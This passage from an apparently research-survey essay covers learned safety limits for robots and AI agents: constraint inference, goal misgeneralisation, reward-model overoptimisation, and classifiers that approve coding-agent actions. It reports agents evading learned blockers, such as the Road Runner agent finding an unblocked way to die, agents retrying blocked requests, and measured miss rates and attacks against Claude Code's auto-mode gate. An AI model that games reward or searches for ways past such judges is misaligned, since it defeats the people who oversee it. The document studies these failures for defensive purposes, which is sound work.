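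Extra sensors can help during training even if the robot doesn't carry them. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that saw only the ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan every time, though earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. But the researchers added infrared images because they already knew heat was the danger. In older robots, designers choose the model's variables, so the model can include temperature even if the robot can't measure it. Kim and colleagues warn that when features are learned, the variable itself may be missing, with nothing in the system to show that it is.

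### Features borrowed from pretrained models

Vision models trained on very large image collections may keep more information than a world model trained on one robot's recordings. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) built safety filters on such models, left the models unchanged, and tested the filters on recordings of simulated accidents. They were competitive with filters given the vehicles' true positions.

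A broader comparison, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It tested five pretrained models in four simulated settings, including driving and a humanoid that puts an apple in a bowl. Features learned for the specific task could match or beat the pretrained models when those were left unchanged. Adjusting the pretrained models while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance. Both studies are fairly easy tests because they mostly concern collisions, which are visible and which everyone wants to avoid.

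Pretrained features can also replace part of the hand-made list while people keep control of the rest. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, use pretrained vision models to find objects in a video and pick points on them to track. Their system then infers constraints from how a person moved the objects, but the researchers limited these constraints to minimum distances and alignments with a fixed direction. It could therefore learn to keep a cup upright, but not to keep wax below 72°C.

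Models trained on language have learned much more about harm. *HazardArena* (2026) used models that process both text and images to judge whether a robot's planned action was dangerous.

| Judge | Input | Unsafe scenes it caught | Safe scenes it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
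| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

Nobody gave these judges a list of dangerous objects, so this is progress on the problem of listing features. But with only the image, the smaller model refused everything and the larger one missed three quarters of the hazards. Most of the useful information came from the text, which names the task and the planned interaction, so another part of the system has to describe the action in words first. The judges presumably learned what counts as dangerous from human writing, so designers who use one still depend on values that other people have written down, even if they don't state any themselves.

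*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) makes that dependence explicit. When demonstrations differ in ways the instruction does not explain, its system prompts a language model to suggest which human preferences might account for the difference, then uses the answer to decide which parts of the scene matter. Choosing the features in this design is therefore a limited form of value learning.

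A model may register a hazard and still not avoid it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three pretrained robot models on about 1,500 videos in which a danger develops into visible harm. Activity in their vision and language components became more unusual as the harm approached, though controlling for motion and appearance removed about two thirds of the change. The actions the models began to take still moved mostly towards the danger. Whatever the models had learned about hazards, they would still have needed a weight or a limit, from Alice's room or from someone's labels, to make them stay away.

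## Whether a learned limit still holds in a new task or a more capable system

A robot with good features may infer from Alice's walks that it must not break the vase. She will then want it to do jobs she never demonstrated, and it may be faster or stronger than she is. Whether the limit still holds in these cases depends partly on the form in which the robot learns it.

### A separate limit or a corrected reward

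*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning from the same safe demonstrations. Both learners are given the task's reward. One infers a separate constraint from high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. The other infers a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behaviour earn the highest corrected total. The second is closer to value learning because it combines the task and the safety notion in a single score.

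Their example has two paths. The first earns 2 points but passes through an unsafe state, and the second earns 1. The expert takes the second. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, since it lowers the first path's score to 0.9. In a slightly different task, the first path earns 2.1 and the second earns 0.9. The same correction lowers the first path's score only to 1.0, so the robot goes through the unsafe state. A constraint against entering that state would still rule out the first path, however many points it earned.

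Yue and colleagues also work through a version on a grid two squares wide and five long. The agent starts at one end of a column, the goal at the other end is worth 10 points, and the middle square of the column is off limits. Each step of delay multiplies the goal's value by 0.7. A correction of −3 on the forbidden square is enough to make the agent go around it:

Straight on: 0.49 × 10 − 3 = 1.9

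Detour: 0.24 × 10 = 2.4

They then raise the goal's value to 20 and make the agent sometimes slip on four of the squares. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 and the detour only 4.0, so the agent crosses the forbidden square. Even with the original movement rules, the correction fails once the goal is worth more than about 12 points.

A correction of −100 would have fitted the demonstrations as well as −3 did, and would have held until the goal was worth about 400. But to know that they needed −100 rather than −3, designers would have to know in advance how valuable future tasks could be. A valuable enough task can override the weights RLSP infers in the same way.

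### What the separate limit costs to learn

The constraint takes more data. In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, a learner can pick any state and action, see where the action leads, and see what the expert would do in that state. Since many constraints or corrections fit the same behaviour, they measure how accurately the learner recovers the whole set that fits. To reach accuracy ε, the number of samples n is at most, ignoring logarithmic factors:

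Reward correction: n ≤ 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

Separate constraint: n ≤ γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount per step, and σ combines several other constants. Apart from those constants, the second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and about 11 when γ is 0.7, the value used in the gridworlds.

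The extra factor arises because the constraint learner must estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's. The constant σ grows when some action is worth nearly the same as the expert's, because the learner then needs many samples to tell which is better. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the constraint learner always needs more data. In the experiments, though, the correction learner converged faster on the original task.

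### When the limit carries over

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned constraint transfers safely to a new environment under two conditions. The constraint must be hard, meaning it allows no violations, and some of the same forbidden actions must increase reward in both the old and new environments. The learned constraint then blocks all of these shared actions.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions that are rewarding only in the new task. RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase for the same reason, and storing the safety notion as a constraint doesn't solve the problem.

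A second theorem limits how much performance the learned constraint can cost. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that the agent explores every permitted state:

loss ≤ (2/η) · max( d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/κ )

Here d is the error in the learned constraint, and θ is an angle that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. If they respond identically, θ is 0 and so is the first term. The loss from using the constraint with the new rewards but the old dynamics is at most ε₁, and η and κ are constants.

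The bound is too loose to predict an actual loss. One factor in 1/κ is the number of states times |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. For a grid of 49 squares with eight actions and γ at 0.7, that factor alone is about 3.2 million. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what should stay similar.

The experiments used four gridworlds of that size. The goal was worth 1 point in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the new ones, and the share of the agent's moves that were random rose from 5% to 10%. The reward corrections led to unsafe behaviour in the new environments. With the separate constraints, violations fell to zero and the rewards approached the expert's.

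Yue and colleagues made a much smaller change in a test with a simulated running "cheetah". They blocked the region behind a certain point, then raised the rewards by 10% and added noise to what the cheetah observed. The correction again failed to prevent violations, while the constraint transferred better. These results come from only three training runs per method, but they agree with the calculation for the two paths.

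A separate constraint has a smaller advantage over the correction when the constraint is soft, meaning that it limits only the total cost. In one gridworld, the correction stayed safe when the new goal was worth up to 1.4 points and failed from 1.6, while the separate constraint stayed safe at every value tested, up to 2. But a change in how the world responds to actions can make the learned constraint fail. Suppose the limit is 0.8 and the true cost of entering a certain square is 1. A learner that infers a cost of 0.85 can still explain why the expert avoids the square, since 0.85 is over the limit. If the agent now slips aside on 10% of its attempts to enter, the learner calculates an expected cost of 0.765, which is within the limit, even though the true expected cost of 0.9 exceeds it.

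### A simpler learner that did as well

A year earlier, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A constraint learner usually adjusts a policy, a constraint and a multiplier that sets how heavily violations count. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is redundant if the learner can scale its constraint freely, because doubling the constraint has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. In that case, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can learn the constraint.

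The tests used five simulated bodies, mostly with limits on how far the body could move in one direction. The best version of the method earned more reward before its first violation than a standard constraint learner did, and it broke the limits in fewer episodes. The differences were statistically significant on all four summary measures of reward and on three of the four for violations. Both methods kept violations close to zero on the cheetah task when 20%, 50% or 80% of the "expert" runs were unsafe.

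The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies. Results varied a good deal between runs, and Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that the simpler method is always better, only that nothing is lost in transfer. The learned term differs from a constraint only in scale, so designers can take it out of the reward and impose it as a constraint on the new task, with a new multiplier.

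They did not test this claim. Yue and colleagues tested a different procedure, which adds the old correction to the new reward, so the two papers are compatible. In the grid with the forbidden square, designers could treat the correction of −3 as a cost of 3 and allow a total cost of zero. The agent would then avoid the square whether the goal was worth 10 points or 20. This suggests that designers can use the less demanding learner, as long as they keep what it learns separate from the task reward and enforce it as a limit.

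Anyone who wants to enforce a learned cost with an allowance of zero would first have to remove its small errors. A stray cost of 0.01 on a harmless square makes almost no difference as a penalty, but an allowance of zero rules out the square entirely. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this problem by pushing the learned cost towards zero wherever the expert went, but this doesn't help with harmless squares the expert never visited.

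### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that a learned limit usually covers both the failures the expert wanted to avoid and the states from which those failures are inevitable.

Their example is a driver in a forest. The failure set contains every state in which the car has hit a tree. A larger set also includes the states in which the car can no longer avoid hitting one, for instance because it is heading for a trunk too fast to brake or swerve. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

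Qadri and colleagues first prove that the best routes are the same whether a driver avoids only the failure set or the whole tube. The trees are inside the tube, so a driver who stays out of the tube misses the trees. Every path from inside the tube ends in a crash, so a driver who always misses the trees must also have stayed out of the tube. We therefore can't tell from safe driving which of the two sets the driver meant to avoid.

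They then show which one the learner finds. It starts without a constraint and behaves randomly enough to visit every state now and then. A classifier compares its visits with the expert's:

c(s) = log( learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s )

If the expert never visits a state, the ratio there is infinite and the classifier marks the state as forbidden. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least sometimes, the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube. One expert doing one task is unlikely to visit all the states outside the tube, but many tasks together come closer.

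To test this without a perfect learner, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that has to get around a circular obstacle. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 unless its controls change that. In an agile version, the controls can change the speed by up to 1.5, so the car can reverse at 0.9. In a sluggish version, they can change it by only 0.7, so the car can reverse at 0.1. The agile car also turns about twice as fast. A disturbance such as wind can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, enough to drive the sluggish car into an obstacle just ahead of it, even in full reverse.

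Qadri and colleagues computed the true tube for each car on a grid of eight million states. They then trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal, and applied the multi-task method that Kim, Swamy and colleagues had used to recover the walls of a maze. The limit learned from the agile car was close to the obstacle itself, while the one learned from the sluggish car was visibly larger and resembled that car's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited.

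This may explain why earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set. They mostly worked with agile systems, where the two sets are nearly the same.

### Faster and slower robots

The tube depends on what the demonstrator's body can do, so a limit learned from one body may not suit another. For example, a heavy cart rolling towards a vase at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A nimble robot that brakes four times as hard needs half a metre. Demonstrations by the cart teach the limit "never be within 2 metres of the vase at this speed", and the nimble robot will obey it even though it could safely go closer.

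Limits transfer better from an agile demonstrator to a sluggish system than the other way round. A sluggish cart that has learned the half-metre limit will still start braking at 2 metres if it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, because braking later would carry it into the forbidden region. A limit learned from a moderately agile demonstrator can still make a sluggish system too cautious, because the forbidden region already includes the demonstrator's safety margin and the system may add its own.

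Qadri and colleagues derived these cases mathematically but did not run the transfers. In all of them the mistake is excess caution, because the tube always contains the failure set. That is encouraging for teaching limits to systems more agile than people, but in a tight space the transferred limit may leave no permitted route.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate limit from each of several bodies and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. With the cart and the nimble robot, this would leave the half-metre limit. The combined limit can't be tighter than the most agile demonstrator's, and it misses any hazard that even one of the learned limits misses. If each of five learned limits has an independent 5% chance of missing a real hazard, the combined limit has a 23% chance of missing it. They have not tested the idea.

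Better features might also help. Their learner saw only the car's position and heading. They point out that researchers who expect learned rewards to transfer usually assume features that mean the same thing for every body, such as contact with a tree. This again raises the question of who supplies the features.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In the work above, designers have an explicit limit or correction that they can carry to the next task. Often, though, training shapes a system's whole behaviour without producing a separate limit or correction, and designers hope that the system has learned the limit they meant. One way this can fail is goal misgeneralisation, where the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

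*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including the first two cases below. The other two come from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | During training | In the new situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, often past the coin |
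| Open chests with keys | Chests outnumber keys two to one | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Episodes are short and monsters are nearly always present | Episodes are long enough for the monsters to die out | Went on collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Visit spheres in the right order | A partner shows the right order | The partner shows a wrong order | Followed the partner and kept losing points |

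The reward was correct in every case. A learned safety concept can go wrong in the same way. If all the vases in a robot's training homes stand on rugs, the robot may learn to avoid rugs instead of vases, and nobody will notice until it encounters a vase on a bare floor.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. The apple collector recovered when its training episodes lasted 100 steps instead of 25. But in both cases the researchers knew which coincidence to break. Variation over too small a range may also achieve little. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near one corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

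Greater capability doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a better model of the world may do more harm if its goal is wrong, because it plans more competently towards that goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that an agent which performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment really works, but no such proof covers the agent's goal. So even if Shah is right that powerful systems will know how vases break, they may not have learned the intended limit on breaking them.

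Even perfect labels don't guarantee that a learned limit will hold in a new task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent that trains only on correct labels. It may learn to predict either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give, and the two are indistinguishable until the engineer makes a mistake. A household robot could likewise learn to avoid all damage or only damage that Alice would notice.

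*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents that failed in new levels had not simply become incompetent, since they scored well on an unintended goal that had never been part of their training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that found the right goal after it continued to learn in the new levels without any information about rewards. This result is promising for collecting coins, but a robot learning to avoid breaking vases this way would be resolving its uncertainty in a room where it could already break one.

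*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

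The agent often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. Brown and Young built a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history, and it also worked for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

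If this holds for larger systems, they may only weakly learn a safety notion that developers add late in training, when an older habit already earns most of the reward. But developers could also predict some of these failures before deployment. The evidence so far comes only from toy mazes, and results differ even there. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

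### Abilities that no demonstrator had

A nimble robot that has learned from a cart does the same things better. A robot that can do something new is a harder case. Suppose it has long arms and can reach a high shelf that Alice can't. She has never taken anything down from that shelf, but this is no evidence that she would mind the robot doing so.

What the robot learns about the shelf depends on whose body the designers simulate while inferring the limit. If they simulate Alice's, neither she nor the learner reaches the shelf, so the ratio in the classifier's formula is zero divided by zero. A neural network will still produce some number for the shelf, but nothing in the data determines it. If the designers simulate the robot's body, the learner reaches the shelf and Alice never does, so the classifier forbids it and the robot loses the main benefit of its long arms. The robot could ask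 Alice about the shelf, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot does about features it is unsure of, but only if someone has given it a feature for the shelf.

A robot can also gain new abilities gradually, without anyone changing it or its task. In another of Shah and colleagues' 2022 experiments, an agent earns points for chopping down trees. The trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to stop chopping when they become scarce. The agent never stops learning, and at first it chops so badly that any improvement raises its score. This early experience fits "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well.

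As its skill grew, the agent usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It then learned to leave the last few standing, and the forest recovered to between six and nine trees. A limit inferred from the early period would not have prevented the overcutting, because an agent that can't exhaust the forest never has to hold back. When the rules were changed so that a bare forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down the last tree, and no later learning could bring the forest back.

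## Whether a learned notion survives being optimised against

A limit that a robot has learned can fail even on the task where the robot learned it, if the robot searches hard enough for reward. The robot compares many plans, and if harmful plans earn more reward, it will tend to pick a harmful plan that the limit doesn't rule out.

### Why a 1% miss rate is not enough

Suppose Alice's robot considers 1,000 plans for a job, and 100 of them would break something. A learned judge (a classifier that approves or rejects plans) rejects 99 of the 100 and approves all the safe ones. Only one of the 901 approved plans is harmful, so a robot that chose among them at random would almost never break anything. But if breaking things saves time, as it does in the vase room, the harmful plan gets the highest reward and the robot chooses it.

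If the judge misses a fraction m of harmful plans and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful plans gets through is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Miss rate | 100 harmful plans | 500 harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

A robot that considers a hundred times as many harmful plans needs a judge about a hundred times as accurate to stay equally safe.

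Errors are rarely independent, because they tend to have common causes. Suppose the 100 harmful plans fall into ten groups of ten similar plans, and the judge gets each group entirely right or wrong. With a 1% miss rate, the chance that it approves at least one harmful plan is 10%, compared with 63% if the errors were independent. But when the judge does fail, it approves all ten plans in a group, and it will approve them again on the next job.

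The results of a search can also be worse than the formula suggests. A system that learns from each rejection can concentrate on the kinds of plan the judge approves, so its hundredth attempt is more likely to succeed than its first. Its plans may also stop resembling the ones designers used to measure the 1%.

### A blocker for Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a learned veto on agents learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and replaced any catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of the training. The game's score defined the task, so the blocker only had to learn what to forbid.

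| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. So a learned notion can still work when an agent optimises against it, at least when the notion is as simple as a line on a screen.

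In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by losing a life at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the harder second level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of losing a life, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker. Random exploration and a reward for whatever worked were enough for the agent to get past the blocker without understanding it.

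Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training labels and then retrained it. This cut the agent's death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about one death every 10,000 frames. People could therefore fix much of the problem, but not all of it, once they had seen it.

Collecting better data takes a lot of human time, which they estimate like this:

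human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Teaching a judge what to block takes more work when the agent already behaves well, because the agent provides fewer examples of catastrophes. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempted catastrophe every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days.

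Another remedy is to keep training the judge as the agent changes. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training real robots in which an intervention agent learns alongside the policy it supervises. The intervention agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and a person can still take over.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

People can recognise an injury in a story much more easily than they can define one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how reliably a classifier could learn to recognise such injuries. In this system, one model adds a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier rejects any continuation it rates as likely to involve an injury to a character.

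The researchers improved the classifier through adversarial training. Contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the researchers added these to its training data. Later rounds used automatic paraphrases and a software tool that helped the contractors find more failures.

The final classifier rejected any continuation that it rated more than 0.18% likely to be injurious. Of about 100,000 ordinary snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier missed 2 of them (0.08%). It also rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, but this hardly mattered, because the first model could write another sentence. Human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Rejecting 24.5% of safe options would be too much for a robot with only three routes to a door.

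The adversarial training did not change the miss rate on ordinary text, which was only 2 in 2,447 (0.08%) both before and after. But contractors who were searching for failures with the tool took 26 minutes on average to find one after the training, compared with 13 minutes before. Testing on ordinary text alone would therefore have revealed neither this improvement nor the failures that remained.

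Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes constructing an explicitly violent continuation that the classifier accepted. Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

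He didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't work. The classifiers were small, and most of the contractors' examples were borderline. A classifier could also let an injury through because it misunderstood the sentence. The catastrophes that worried the team most take skill to cause, so a capable system with the right incentives should find them easy to avoid. Like trained corrigibility, that hope depends on the system's own disposition rather than on an outside judge.

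### What happens when the learned score is the target

Developers of language models often maximise a learned score. The score comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. This is closer to value learning than to learning a narrow safety notion, but researchers have measured the effects of optimisation most carefully here.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to avoid the cost of collecting human judgements. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

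They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score R followed these curves:

Best of n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly they disappear. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a gold score of 1, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises d to 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

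Simple random noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score. The proxy's errors must therefore be of a worse kind, such as errors that grow as answers become less familiar.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model was planning to raise its score.

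The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the results of Gao and colleagues as the closest precedent, and notes that they found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

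### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

The judges in these early experiments were weak by current standards. Developers now use far more capable models to approve the actions of coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running most commands, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that handles these approvals instead. It has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is close to deciding whether the action is a side effect.

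The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast filter first flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reconsiders the flagged actions more carefully. Anthropic measured both stages on real and synthetic actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
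|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Blocking a quarter of harmless actions, as the injury classifier did, would make a coding agent very frustrating to use. The second stage reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but the miss rate on unauthorised actions rises to 17%. That is about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

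In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Because these errors share a cause, they will probably cluster around vague requests.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested Claude Code's auto mode. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting its classifier. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly flagged 32% of the legitimate ones.

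These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because the two tests used different kinds of actions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' ordinary sessions. The gap between 17% and 70% shows how much a miss rate depends on which actions reach the judge. An agent that searches for ways around a limit changes which actions those are.

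Auto mode may still be safer than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. As the testers tired of the prompts, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

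Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, look for attacks that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the whole set, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the improvement was not limited to attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

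### Why several judges can fail together

Judges that receive the same incomplete information tend to make the same mistakes. If two such judges each miss 1% of harmful plans, the share that gets past both will therefore tend to be higher than the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because the two projects define it differently. A judge that sees only the command can't tell which it will delete.

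Caper's developers tested several judges on two sets of tasks. SABER contains development tasks with hidden hazards. In YoloFS-Ext, an innocent-looking tool destroys a file, and each dangerous task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Among the systems tested, CARE mainly applies written rules to commands and passes unclear cases to a language model, while Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the judge what the command did.

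| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so these figures don't describe the released product exactly. A cleaner comparison is with Caper's own judge when it didn't have the report of what the command did. It let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Better information reduced both kinds of error, as a separate encoder did for the robot that had to avoid a block in a maze. But neither benchmark includes an opponent that adapts to Caper, for example with a tool that behaves differently when it runs again.

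Adding a judge also adds false alarms. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests with known right answers. The best model wrongly approved only 1 of the 448 forbidden requests, but even at that rate, 500 independent attempts would have a 67% chance of getting at least one through. Requiring a second model to agree removed that one wrong approval but also blocked 171 lawful requests that the first model had approved.

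A judge can also appear strict because it fails to give usable answers. In another of their tests, a smaller model using one response format let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but in 58 of those cases it had given no usable answer, which blocked the request automatically. It also let through only 10 of the 80 lawful requests.

### Whether a veto is safer than a target

Defenders of learned limits can reply that the results on reward models don't apply to such limits. A system that maximises a learned score gains by pushing the score to extremes, where the model's errors are often largest, whereas a system that only has to stay within a limit gains nothing from doing so by a wide margin.

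Suppose a judge gives each plan a safety score. An agent that uses the score as a target adds it to the task reward, while an agent that uses it as a veto rejects every plan that scores below zero and ignores the score when choosing among the rest.

| Plan | Harmful? | Task reward | Safety score | Total with a target | Passes the veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | No | 4 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
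| Direct route | Yes | 6 | −5 | 1 | No |
| Unusual direct route | Yes | 6 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Strange plan that the judge badly misreads | Yes | 1 | 50 | 51 | Yes |

With the target, the robot chooses the strange plan because of its enormous score. With the veto, that plan is worth only 1 point, so the robot instead chooses the unusual direct route, which passes because of a much smaller error and earns more points than the detour. The veto protects against large errors on plans that are otherwise useless, but not against small errors on harmful plans that earn many points.

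The Atari experiments support both parts of this claim. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised for each catastrophe but faced no veto. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, the agents kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were and had to cause more of them to relearn it. A veto doesn't depend on the agent's memory, an advantage separate from the one about extreme scores. But the Road Runner agent still found a gap in the blocker's veto, because dying led to a high reward.

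How much an agent can search also depends on what happens after a refusal. Auto mode gives the agent the reason an action was blocked and prompts it to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is available. If a judge had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent would get at least one of three attempts past it 43% of the time, and at least one of seven 73% of the time.

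*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that agents do sometimes persist like this. A gate blocked forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps of coding work, and in one of those steps the agent tried seven times. The gate held because it applied a fixed rule, so repeating a request couldn't get it through by chance.

### Whether written rules fare better

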